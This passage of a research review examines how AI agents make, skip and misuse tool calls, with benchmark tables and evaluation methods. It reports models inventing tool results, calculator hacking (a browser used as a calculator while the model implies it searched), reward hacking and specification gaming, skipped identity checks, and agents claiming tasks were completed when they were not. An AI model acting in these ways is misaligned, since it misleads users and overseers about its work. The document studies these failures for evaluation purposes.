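On the other 200 pairs, adding this vector to the hidden state made the model start a call on every "discuss" request, and subtracting it stopped the call on every "write" request. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because changing the state changed the behavior.

The vector also worked outside the coding requests, though less reliably. In long customer-support conversations with 16 to 43 tools, adding it made the model call a tool in 70.0% of the turns where it would otherwise have replied in text, and subtracting it stopped 36.7% of the calls. A random vector of the same size changed the decision in at most 1.5% of turns.

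The researchers then removed parts of the prompt to find what causes the tendency to call tools. The table gives the average probability that the reply starts with a tool call.

| Prompt contents besides the request | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| Role, tool descriptions and call format | 85% | 0.4% |
| Role and tool descriptions | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Role and call format | 95% | 41% |
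| Call format only | 100% | 99.5% |

A model's tendency to call tools comes mostly from the text that shows it how to write a call. Words such as "discuss" then suppress that tendency. When Gong and colleagues switched off five of the internal features most responsible for the suppression, calls on the analysis requests rose to 25.5% with the wording unchanged. They found the same general pattern in seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, although the vector transferred poorly to new kinds of request in Granite.

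This suggests that a model can understand a requirement and still not follow it because another phrase in the prompt influences it in the opposite direction. This explanation fits the effect of asking for the answer alone, and perhaps the collapse of the Llama models when asked to reason first, but Gong and colleagues did not test either case or any Llama model. They also measured only whether the model began a call.

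A model that is required to call a tool could still call the wrong one. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports that the choice of tool can also be read from the hidden state. In two Gemma 3 models, wrong calls were 14 to 21 times as common on requests where the two leading tools were closest as on requests where they were furthest apart.

### Whether the call format weakens reasoning

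Albert's token counts showed that a forced call can cut out thinking, but they didn't measure the effect on accuracy. The closest test of that effect in When2Tool uses a stricter form of prefill. The harness writes the opening of a structured call or a final answer, rather than a sentence, and the model can't reverse that choice. Anthropic's API forces calls in a similar way.

At the lowest threshold, where the harness steers the most tasks toward a tool, the two forms of prefill gave these results on the single-step tasks:

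| Model | Opening sentence | Forced format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.8% (2,512 calls) | 85.3% (2,765) |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.1% (2,216) | 91.6% (2,222) |
| Qwen3-14B | 94.3% (2,128) | 93.6% (2,111) |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% (1,996) | 92.9% (2,053) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2% (3,027) | 79.9% (3,561) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.4% (2,976) | 79.0% (3,609) |

Forcing the format changed little for the three larger Qwen3 models, helped one Llama model by 10.7 points, and hurt the other by 9.4. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forced calls, because the harness also forced an immediate answer on tasks that the probe classified as easy, and those answers, like the forced calls, came without reasoning.

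*Natural Language Tools* (2025) cites another often-quoted result, a 2024 finding that requiring output in JSON, the structured format of most tool calls, lowered accuracy on school math problems by 27.3 percentage points. This finding concerns answers more than tool calls, because a model that must put its whole answer in JSON may be unable to work through the problem, while one that only calls a calculator in JSON can still reason before or after the call if the harness allows it.

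Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured the harm from the calling procedure separately from the benefit of the tools. They gave six models questions about financial tables and competition-style math problems under three conditions: no tools, working tools, and tools that always returned "no information". Models with tools could choose whether to call them. Each cell lists accuracy under the three conditions, in that order.

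| Model | Financial tables | Math problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73 / 62 / 54% | 82 / 82 / 79% |
| Phi-4 | 75 / 57 / 53% | 84 / 76 / 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 / 22 / 19% | 56 / 30 / 20% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71 / 61 / 29% | 85 / 86 / 84% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 74 / 46 / 45% | 77 / 68 / 65% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74 / 70 / 68% | 80 / 64 / 65% |

With working tools, all six models did worse on the table questions than when they reasoned without tools, and four did worse on the math. In most cases, working tools were only slightly better than useless ones, so the calling procedure accounts for most of the loss. Some of the loss may be specific to the harness, which used plain-text calls and limited how much the model could write. Four models kept calling the useless tools until they reached the call limit on 17% to 68% of the table questions.

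On the molecule questions, in the same harness, tools raised every model's accuracy well above reasoning alone, from 46% to 94% for Llama-3.1-8B. Results on the table and math questions differed because those tools returned values that the model still had to combine, while the molecule tools returned the answer. The other required-call results mostly fit this pattern, with large gains on squaring long numbers and losses on word problems. Requiring a call is likely to help when one call returns what the user asked for, but it is much riskier when the model has to plan a calculation around the tool.

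### What would settle the question

None of these tests gives a compliance rate for a leading model of late 2026, and Anthropic publishes no such rate for Fable 5.1. Almost all the detailed evidence comes from open-weight models with at most 72 billion parameters, often with thinking switched off. The only hint about the effect of thinking comes from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, who found that Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on reasoned instead of calling a tool in most of their runs.

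To settle the question, an experiment would need to run current models on the same tasks under four conditions: no requirement, a requirement in the prompt, a forced call through the API where the provider allows it, and a harness that rejects answers without a call. It would repeat each condition at several levels of thinking, since a forced call may hurt mainly by removing thinking. It would also need several wordings of each prompt, because in the molecule test Qwen2.5-72B went from almost never calling tools to usually calling them, depending on the wording.

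The researchers would have to record whether each task had an executed call, because the total number of calls doesn't show how many tasks had none. They should also run a condition in which the harness puts the tool's result directly in the prompt. If a model does well with the result supplied but badly when required to call the tool, its problem is obtaining the result. A stricter requirement won't help a model that does badly in both conditions.

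The set would also need to be large. If a model is right about 90% of the time, two independent runs of 450 tasks can differ by 4 points by chance, so detecting a 1-point effect would take at least 7,000 tasks, or a task-by-task comparison that removes some of the noise. The set would also need to include both tasks where the tool returns the answer and tasks where it returns only part of it, with separate results for each. The average effect could be near zero even if the requirement helped a lot on one kind of task and did real harm on the other.

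## Does the answer come from the tool's result?

An executed call in the trace shows that the tool ran, but not that the answer depends on its result. The factoring agent could ignore the factors its program found, or call the tool only to meet the requirement and then come up with two numbers itself. It could also give the right factors but claim that a second program confirmed both are prime, when no second program ran. A harness that checks only for a call to `run_python` would accept all three answers.

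A correct answer doesn't show that the model used the tool's result if the model could have recalled the answer from memory. Researchers therefore have the tool return a value the model would not produce by itself, and check whether the answer contains that value.

### Tools that contradict memory

*ToolFailBench*, published in July 2026, tests this with 750 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In one example, a stock-price tool returns $247.83 when the model's training data suggest about $180. If the model answers $247.83, the number almost certainly came from the tool. An answer near $180 suggests that the model answered from memory, although it could also have made the number up. Another 250 tasks are controls with the same tools attached, but their questions are about common knowledge, such as the meaning of a financial term.

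Each run has two steps. The model first receives the question with `tool_choice` set to `auto`. If it calls the tool, the harness returns the planted value and sets `tool_choice` to `none`, so the model has to write its answer. This separates the decision to call from the use of the result, but it also prevents the model from checking a suspicious value with a second call.

The benchmark labels each failure as a tool skip, result ignoring, output fabrication or unnecessary tool use. Output fabrication means the model called the tool but invented details, such as a date or a percentage, that the tool did not return. Unnecessary tool use means a call on a control task.

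A set of fixed rules and two judge models vote on the label. The table shows seven of the 19 models. The first four columns cover the 750 tasks that need a tool, and they add up to 100%.

| Model | Clean use | Skipped the call | Ignored the result | Added invented data | Called a tool on controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% | 0.81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
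| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.00% | 18.57% | 2.02% | 0.40% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.03% | 26.48% | 2.82% | 0.67% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% | 77.73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% | 98.39% |

Averaged over 19 models, 75% of answers used the tool cleanly, 19% skipped it, 5% ignored the result and 1% added invented data. Skipping was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B. Differences of a few points between models mean little, since scoring with the fixed rules alone would lower average clean use to 71%. These rules sometimes reject answers that state the right value in different words.

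The models skipped these calls even though the finance prompt required them to call the relevant tool for any specific value and included the instruction "Do not answer from memory." The prompt also defined the tool's return as ground truth and labeled this the most important rule, so the models that ignored a result were breaking an explicit rule too.

Models ignored tool results most often in finance. Among the 17 models outside the Llama family, the median rate of ignored results, as measured by the fixed rules, was 12.24% in finance and 0.68% in cybersecurity. Models may have memorized share prices and price-earnings ratios better than the details of a software flaw. But the three raters also agreed least often on the finance tasks, so some of the gap may come from labeling.

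The required answer format may help explain the answers that cited a tool that had never run. The finance prompt's sample answer opens with "Per" and the tool's name. Some of GLM-4-9B's answers followed this pattern, although the model made no clean executed calls on the tasks that needed one. *ToolFailBench* leaves this model out of its ranking.

### What a requirement could repair

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much enforcing the call could achieve. Suppose every skip became a call, and the model used the extra results as well as it used the others:

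clean use with every call made = clean use ÷ (100% − skip rate)

For Grok-4.3, this gives 86.33 ÷ 88.20, or about 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would reach 94%, and Llama-3.1-8B only 60%. Llama-3.1-8B ignored 38% of the results it received, compared with about 2% for Grok-4.3, so more calls would mainly increase the number of results that the Llama model ignores.

The estimate is probably optimistic. A model may skip the tool mostly when it has a strong memory of the value, which could also make it more likely to ignore the result. *ToolFailBench* never forced a call, so it can't show what the models would have done with results they didn't request.

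Some of the skips would also need a different remedy. The judges' instructions define skips to include refusals to answer, calls written as plain text, and calls to the wrong tool. Wrong-tool calls may explain why Llama-3.1-8B apparently called a tool on only 79% of the tasks that needed one, compared with 98% of the controls. Since it called tools on almost all the controls, it more likely chose the wrong one of the nine available tools on some tasks than failed to call any. An instruction to call a tool would not correct this, but an API setting that names the tool would.

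A blanket requirement would also apply to the controls. Grok-4.3 handled 97% of them correctly, nearly always without a call. If it had to call a tool every time, its score on the controls would fall to zero by definition, even if every answer were right. Across all 1,000 tasks, its share of correct labels would fall from about 89% to 73%, despite the near-perfect score on the tasks that need a tool.

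### When the tool is wrong

*ToolFailBench* scores the returned value as correct, so a model that rejects an implausible price fails the task. In ordinary use, the price might be wrong because the tool returned stale data or looked up a different company with a similar name, and the model would then do better to keep its own answer.

In August 2026, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, tested whether models can tell these situations apart. They used 542 factual questions with short, verified answers. The model first answered each question without a tool, and the prompt required a best guess. It then received the same question with a tool result that the researchers had chosen, which was either correct or a plausible wrong answer of the same type, such as a different person or date. Because the researchers knew the right answer, they could work out what the model should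 do in each case:

| | Tool is right | Tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory is right | Give the answer both support | Keep the answer from memory |
| Memory is wrong | Follow the tool | Reject both and report the conflict |

A model that always follows the tool's result succeeds only in the left column, and one that always answers from memory succeeds only in the top row. The table gives results for the four instruction-tuned models, all small and open-weight. The last column comes from a separate test in which the tool returned an error message.

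| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong tool | Followed a right tool | Repeated the tool when both were wrong | Declined to answer after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1% | 93.1% | 78.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 79.4% | 99.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 78.4% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.5% | 91.8% | 86.0% | 80.6% |

The models mostly accepted whatever the tool returned. This can be reasonable, since some of their correct answers were lucky guesses, and a model that is unsure of a date has good reason to prefer a database. The researchers also made the tool wrong far more often than a working tool would be, without warning the models in the standard prompt. Still, a model with useful knowledge should reject a wrong result much more often when it knows the answer than when it doesn't, and these models rarely did.

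The result for Llama-3.1-8B seems to contradict *ToolFailBench*, where the same model ignored 38% of the results it received. Differences between the tasks might explain this. *MemToC* asks for a short answer after a marker, while *ToolFailBench* uses a long prompt with many rules and a detailed answer format. *ToolFailBench* also counts an empty or generic answer as ignoring the result. A small model that loses track of a complicated prompt could therefore ignore many results without preferring its memory to them.

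If a model nearly always adopts the tool's answer, then requiring a call makes the agent about as accurate as its tool. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B show when this would help. A call can correct an answer when memory is wrong and the tool is right, and it can spoil one when memory is right and the tool is wrong:

gain = share of questions memory gets wrong × share the tool gets right × 0.931

loss = share of questions memory gets right × share the tool gets wrong × 0.829

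The 0.829 is the 82.9% of cases in which the model gave up its right answer. If memory and tool make their mistakes independently, and the call does no harm when both are right, the effect of requiring a call on every question would be:

| Memory right | Tool right | Gain | Loss | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 33.5 points | 5.0 points | +28.5 points |
| 95% | 90% | 4.2 points | 7.9 points | −3.7 points |
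| 95% | 99% | 4.6 points | 0.8 points | +3.8 points |

Requiring a tool call easily improves accuracy when the model gets few answers right on its own. If the model is already right 95% of the time, the tool has to be almost as reliable or better for the requirement to help.

Training can improve a model's judgment about which source to believe, but it can also just make the model distrust tools. Varlamov and colleagues trained the four models on examples of the right choice. After training, Gemma-2-9B kept its correct answer when the tool was wrong in 26.9% of cases, up from 9.2%, and it followed correct tools more often. Mistral-7B kept its correct answer in 53.4% of such cases, up from 10.9%, but it followed correct tools only 57.9% of the time, down from 86.0%. It also declined to answer after an error message in 16.2% of cases, down from 73.9%. Training made Qwen2.5-7B slightly more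 likely to abandon a correct answer when the tool was wrong.

A developer may not need the model to choose between conflicting sources. Two people who judged 100 of these conflicts without knowing which source was right generally preferred a reply that pointed out the disagreement. An agent that reports both values gives the user a reason to check them, which the user wouldn't see if the agent silently chose one.

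### When the tool returns nothing usable

A tool can also run without returning an answer. Sethi and colleagues (September 2026) tested this by forcing a call on the first turn, allowing more calls on the next two and forbidding them after that. All the questions concerned fictional records, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, so the model could not answer from memory. Every call returned the same useless result, so the only correct reply was that the lookup had failed.

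They counted two kinds of reply as dishonest. In a fabrication, the model gives a value without any warning, for example "The current balance is $4,182.30." In an unfaithful refusal, it withholds the value and gives a false reason, such as having no access to account balances when the tool exists to provide them. They counted a reply as hedged, not dishonest, if it gave a value with a warning that it might be wrong.

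The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 questions, each under several prompts. The neutral prompt contained no instruction about tool output. The second told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and the third worded that instruction more strongly. The table shows the share of dishonest replies for each of the eight failure types.

| What the tool returned | Neutral | Rely on the returned value | Stronger wording |
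|---|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 30.2% | 45.3% | 46.5% |
| Corrupted value, such as "#Zx!!" | 16.3% | 23.3% | 20.9% |
| Outdated or expired data | 7.0% | 18.6% | 10.5% |
| Response without the needed field | 11.6% | 14.0% | 9.3% |
| Empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Response cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| Server error | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
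| All types | 10.17% | 14.10% | 12.06% |

The last two failure types came with `status: error`, and the model almost always reported them honestly. The other six came with `status: ok`, so the model had to detect on its own that the result was useless. It did worst when something else appeared in place of the value.

Telling the model to rely on the returned value changed the kind of dishonesty more than the amount. The percentages imply that fabrications rose from 58 to 96 of the 688 replies, while unfaithful refusals fell from 12 to 1. A model told to report the tool's value seems less likely to invent an excuse and more likely to produce a value. The effect on the total number of dishonest replies is less certain, because it varied widely between subject areas and the stronger wording gave a lower total than the milder one.

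The word "dishonest" is too harsh for some of these replies. Sethi and colleagues also count a reply as a fabrication when the model passes on the useless content as the answer, as in "The current balance is #Zx!!" That is a bad reply, but few users would take it for a real balance. An invented $4,182.30 is much more dangerous. The 45.3% for redacted values includes both kinds of reply, and a model following the instruction to rely on the returned value could easily repeat "[REDACTED]".

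A tool requirement such as "answer only from the tool's result" doesn't cover what the model should do when there is no usable result. None of the nine agent frameworks (packages of ready-made prompts and software for building agents) that Sethi and colleagues checked includes instructions for a failed tool either. The rate of dishonest replies was highest, at 24.67%, with CrewAI's prompt, which also had the strongest wording requiring a final answer.

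Adding one sentence to the prompt, which told the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering, cut dishonest replies from 14.10% to 0.87% (from 97 to 6 of the 688). With the sentence added, 92 replies became honest and one became dishonest. It also worked in the prompts of three existing frameworks, so its effect did not depend on the wording of the researchers' own prompt. A developer who requires a call could therefore also tell the model that a failed lookup is acceptable and give it a fixed way to report one.

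### Using a browser as a calculator

In a perfunctory call, the model would give the same answer whatever the tool returned. These calls are harder to detect than ignored results because the call succeeds and the answer may not conflict with anything in the trace. They also resemble legitimate checks, in which the model looks up an answer it already has and would change it if the result revealed a mistake.

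The clearest documented case is a behavior in ChatGPT that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call calculator hacking in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched.

Suppose a user asks how much rents in a city rose last year. The model recalls or invents average rents of $1,720 and $1,850, has the browser divide one by the other, and reports a rise of 7.6% as if it had looked the figure up. The division is correct and the trace contains a successful browser call, but the model never looked up either rent, and the user cannot tell this from the answer.

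An agent can have good reason to use a browser to calculate. *Nested Browser-Use Learning for Agentic Information Seeking* (2025) presents this as a strength. Its 30-billion-parameter agent solved a GAIA task by using an online calculator for a computation it would have struggled to do reliably in its own reasoning. The task required a calculation and the agent used the result, whereas in calculator hacking an agent calls the calculator instead of searching.

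OpenAI's researchers tried to predict how often GPT-5.4 would do this. They took real conversations with GPT-5.2, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. Another model graded the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After GPT-5.4's release, the same grader examined real conversations with GPT-5.4. The table gives the rates per 100,000 replies for three of the categories.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
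|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have completed unfinished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, the largest error among the 20 categories. It also got the direction wrong, since it predicted a sharp fall and the rate more than tripled. (The researchers improved their method after the model's release, but fixed the final forecasts before anyone on the team had seen the actual rates.)

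Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between their test set-up and the real service. They suspect the main one was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. The other two forecasts were close, so the same set-up predicted some false claims about work but missed nearly all of the calculator hacking. A developer who tests for perfunctory calls in a simplified harness could easily miss them in the same way.

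An actual rate of 35.2 per 100,000 is about one reply in 2,800. That rate covers all replies in the sample, including those that didn't involve a tool, so the rate among replies that used the browser must be higher. Misstated or invented tool results were almost six times as common, at about one reply in 480. The sample left out business accounts, the API and OpenAI's coding agent, so these rates may not apply to agents that make many calls in a row.

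Ordinary questions were enough to trigger calculator hacking. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-5.1 hacked the calculator at a similar rate to that in its actual use. But public conversations were a much poorer guide to the misbehaviors most connected with agents, including calculator hacking, so this agreement may not hold for other models.

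### Rewards that pay for calls

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Sheahan and Carroll describe GPT-5.1 as having learned to call search superficially. Together, these descriptions suggest that training rewarded browser use without checking whether the model had found anything, but this is an inference, since OpenAI's post does not name the reward.

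A second incentive may have contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists the same behavior as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". A search returns web pages that the model may then have to cite accurately, whereas a calculation doesn't. If training penalized bad citations and rewarded browser use, a calculation would have been an easy way to earn the reward and avoid the penalty.

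It is easy to see why a reward for calls would encourage empty ones. Suppose that training gives a model one point for a correct answer and a bonus, b, for any tool call. Let p be its chance of being right from memory, and q its chance after a real search. Its expected reward is then:

```
no call:                                 p
perfunctory call, answer from memory:    p + b
real search:                             q + b
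```

The bonus makes both a real search and a perfunctory one more attractive than no call, but it doesn't change the difference between them, which is q − p. If a search raises the chance of a right answer from p = 0.6 to q = 0.8, a real search still has a clear advantage. If the model is nearly always right from memory, q − p is close to zero, and even a small drawback of a real search, such as a penalty for long replies, makes the perfunctory call the better choice.

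A model trained this way would therefore make the tool calls that contribute least to its answers on questions it can usually answer from memory. When its memory fails on one of those questions, the user sees a wrong answer that follows a tool call, and may trust it more than an answer given without one. Training that checks whether the model made a required call, but not whether it used the result, would create the same incentive, since passing the check works like the bonus.

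Reasoning models may be especially likely to find such loopholes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models on tasks they could pass by exploiting a flaw in the instructions or the grading. All of them did so at least some of the time, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, and using it to train models to reason substantially increased the rate of exploitation. Some of the tasks included tools, but the study covers exploits in general rather than perfunctory calls specifically.

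Rewarding only the final answer avoids rewarding calls directly, but Zeng and colleagues found that it doesn't discourage useless ones. The CARL method comes closer to doing so, because a call that leaves the estimated chance of success unchanged should earn about no reward. But if the component that makes the estimates has learned that runs with calls usually end well, it may raise its estimate after any call, and even a perfunctory call would then earn a reward.

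A more direct method would reward each tool call by its utility as Wu and colleagues define it, the change the call makes to the score. A perfunctory call would then earn nothing on average, and a call that turned a right answer into a wrong one would earn a negative reward. However, the trainer would also have to run each question without the tool, probably several times.

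## Does a correct answer count if a required step was skipped?

An agent told to use a calculator tool for arithmetic skipped the tool and wrote "$248 + $259 = $507", which is correct. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) found this and similar cases in runs on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. They ask whether such a skip is a bug or a feature, since the agent may have saved time by skipping an unnecessary call. The run would get full marks from evaluators who score the outcome, but not from those who score the procedure.

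### Reasons to score the outcome

If an agent can add two prices correctly without a calculator, calling one doesn't help the user. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that tests which require particular tool calls in a fixed order are brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. It says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks. A score that penalizes valid but unexpected approaches measures how closely the agent follows the expected steps.

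In some of the coding-agent runs studied in *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), the agent succeeded despite skipping a required step. The paper compared each of 1,136 successful runs with other successful runs on the same task. It labelled the 122 runs (10.7%) with the lowest process scores "Lucky Passes", mostly for blind retries, incomplete fixes or missing tests. But 15 of the 122 were valid solutions that took a different approach, so an evaluator who rejected every Lucky Pass would have wrongly rejected about one in eight of them.

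Outcome scoring can be too rigid as well. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after it found a loophole in the airline's policy, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. (The airline might disagree.)

### Reasons to score the procedure

Supporters of procedure scoring reply that a test should predict how an agent will do on new cases. An agent that remembers the factors of 6,340,427 will probably fail on the next number if it skips the tool again. This argument is much weaker for $248 + $259, because an agent that gets that sum right will probably get the next one right too. So a skipped call suggests future errors only if the agent will face cases it can't solve without the tool.

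The evidence on whether a weak process predicts worse results later is indirect. *AgentLens* shows that weak processes can produce passing results, but not that those agents do worse later. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. The successful runs stayed slightly closer to the usual solution path. In 59.8% of the comparisons, the successful run was closer to that path than the average failed run, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

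A single success is a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed again. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran GPT-4o-mini five times on each of τ²-bench's airline tasks. It succeeded in 29.6% of runs, but in all five runs on only 8.0% of the tasks. Newer models are more consistent. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), GPT-5.4 succeeded in all four attempts on about 46% of the airline tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on about 72%. None of these figures shows that skipped steps cause the later failures. To test that, researchers would have to rerun tasks that an agent had solved with and without the required step, and compare how often it succeeded again.

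Some steps matter even if they don't change the answer. Sharma and colleagues found seven cases in which OpenAI's o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying the customer's identity. If the customer is genuine, the account still ends up in the right state, but the check is meant to stop impostors. An evaluator could add impostors to the test so that skipping the check would lead to a wrong outcome. But if one caller in 1,000 is an impostor, a realistic sample of 100 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none, whereas the trace shows a skipped check whether or not the caller is an impostor.

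The two sides partly agree. Anthropic's own example of a grader for a refund agent checks that the refund went through and also requires a call to `verify_identity`. A procedure check can also require certain steps without fixing the whole sequence of calls. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns written manuals into rules such as "check the inventory before assigning a warehouse worker", and any sequence of calls that satisfies the rules passes. The two sides disagree mostly about steps like the calculator call, whose main purpose is to make the answer correct.

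### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how many successes on τ-bench involved a violation. Their framework, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, came out in March 2026 and scores each run on four axes:

- Utility is whether the agent completed the task, by the benchmark's own standard.
- Efficiency covers time, tokens, conversation turns and tool calls.
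- Interaction quality covers how well the agent served the user, for example by answering questions and respecting stated wishes.
- Procedural integrity is whether the agent followed the company's policy and spoke truthfully about the policy, the data and its own actions.

Six yes-or-no checks from the last two axes then form a gate. Each check is worth 1 or 0, and the framework multiplies them:

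gated success = success × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × respect for the user's intent × questions answered

A single zero disqualifies the run. Cao and colleagues call a disqualified success a corrupt success.

In one example, a customer asked Mistral-Large-3 to upgrade a basic economy ticket. Without looking up the economy fares, the agent estimated the new price at $200 and said the upgrade would cost $69. The customer agreed, and the agent made the change, which cost $209. The final database matched the expected one, so τ-bench gave the run a full score.

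Cao and colleagues also say that the agent made up the old fare of $131, because the records showed a payment of $161. They are probably wrong about this, since the new fare was $340, and $340 − $131 is exactly the $209 charged. The other $30 of the payment may have covered something else, such as insurance. The agent still committed a serious violation by inventing the $69.

They ran three models four times on each task. "Disqualified" is the share of successes that failed the gate.

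| Model | Retail: success | Gated | Disqualified | Airline: success | Gated | Disqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 40% | 9% | 78% |

This is the source of the finding that 27–78% of reported successes contained violations. The gate also changed the ranking on the retail tasks, where Mistral-Large-3 beat Kimi-K2-Thinking before the gate was applied but lost afterward.

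### What the 27–78% figure counts

Few of these violations are clearly skipped tool calls. Cao and colleagues read all 131 disqualified airline runs and sorted the violations, of which there were 178 in total:

| Check failed | Typical violation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Policy faithfulness | misstating the airline's rules | 58 |
| Policy compliance | a forbidden action or offer, or a missing required check | 50 |
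| Data faithfulness | details that the tools contradicted or never returned | 37 |
| Execution consistency | promising an action and not carrying it out | 22 |
| Intent and questions | ignoring the user's wishes or a question | 11 |

Skipped checks fall under policy compliance and aren't counted separately, so they make up at most 28% of the 178 violations. The published policy compliance examples are mostly forbidden offers and unnecessary transfers to human staff. More than half of the violations are ungrounded statements about rules or data.

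A tool requirement would have prevented only some of the ungrounded statements. Mistral-Large-3 invented a flight and its price without searching, and a search might have prevented this. GPT-5 did look up a customer who falsely claimed Gold status. The tool returned "regular", but GPT-5 still described the customer as a Gold member when it passed the case to a human.

The figure also depends on how many rules the gate contains. If an agent passes each of six independent checks 95% of the time, it passes all six only 74% of the time (0.95⁶), so the gate would disqualify about a quarter of its successes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their gate treats every violation as equally serious.

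Sharma and colleagues checked runs against a longer list of rules, which they used a language model to extract from τ²-bench's prompts. The list included 68 rules on output alone for one airline task. They found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score, but most of the violations were minor. Across all of that model's runs, 449 of 723 violations consisted of sending the user text and making a tool call in the same message, and only 11 were skipped calculator calls.

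The judge is another source of uncertainty. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge all the runs, including its own. Their manual review confirmed about 94–95% of the disqualified airline runs, so false alarms can't explain the overall result. But they reviewed only successes that GPT-5 had flagged, so the number of missed violations is unknown.

The test itself also caused a few violations. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed a change and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the call. This accounts for 4 of Mistral-Large-3's 14 failures of execution consistency.

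### Agents that say they finished when they had not

A corrupt success reaches the expected final state. An agent can also claim success when the final state is wrong, which Advani (June 2026) calls false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. The study used 9,876 public τ²-bench runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, as well as runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for email, shopping and payments.

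| Setting | Failed runs | False successes among them |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 895 | 47% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld, runs with a stated result | 1,879 | 75.8% |

These are shares of failed runs, which can make false success look more common than it is. The 616 cases in τ²-bench are 6.2% of all its runs. Someone reading a claim of completion has more use for the share of such claims that are false. In τ²-bench that share is at least 7%, a minimum that assumes every successful run also claimed success. In AppWorld, agents claimed success 2,014 times and were wrong 1,425 times, or 71%. However, the AppWorld agents ran on much older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and Advani left out two agent designs that never report failure.

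Rates also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's reasoning often contained an explanation of why the action should have worked instead of a check of whether it had. The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer could check the result, but there were only 15 cases, and Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis.

The labels are not perfect. In τ²-bench, a failed run counted as a false success if its last message contained wording such as "has been processed" and did not admit failure. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200 labels. But a run fails if any required part of the final state is wrong, so an agent that issued a refund but got another detail wrong could be labeled a false success for truthfully saying it had issued the refund. Opus 4.5's loophole booking would also count as a false success if the agent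 said the flight was booked.

### Why language-model judges missed false successes

Advani gave transcripts to five judge models under five prompts and asked whether the agent had completed the task. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed, distinguished false successes from real ones with an AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Adding the full task specification didn't help.

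Advani attributes this to judges treating confident language as evidence of completion. Consistent with this, all the judges rated false successes as less likely to be failures than honest failures were. But removing the closing message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, so confident closing language can't be the whole problem.

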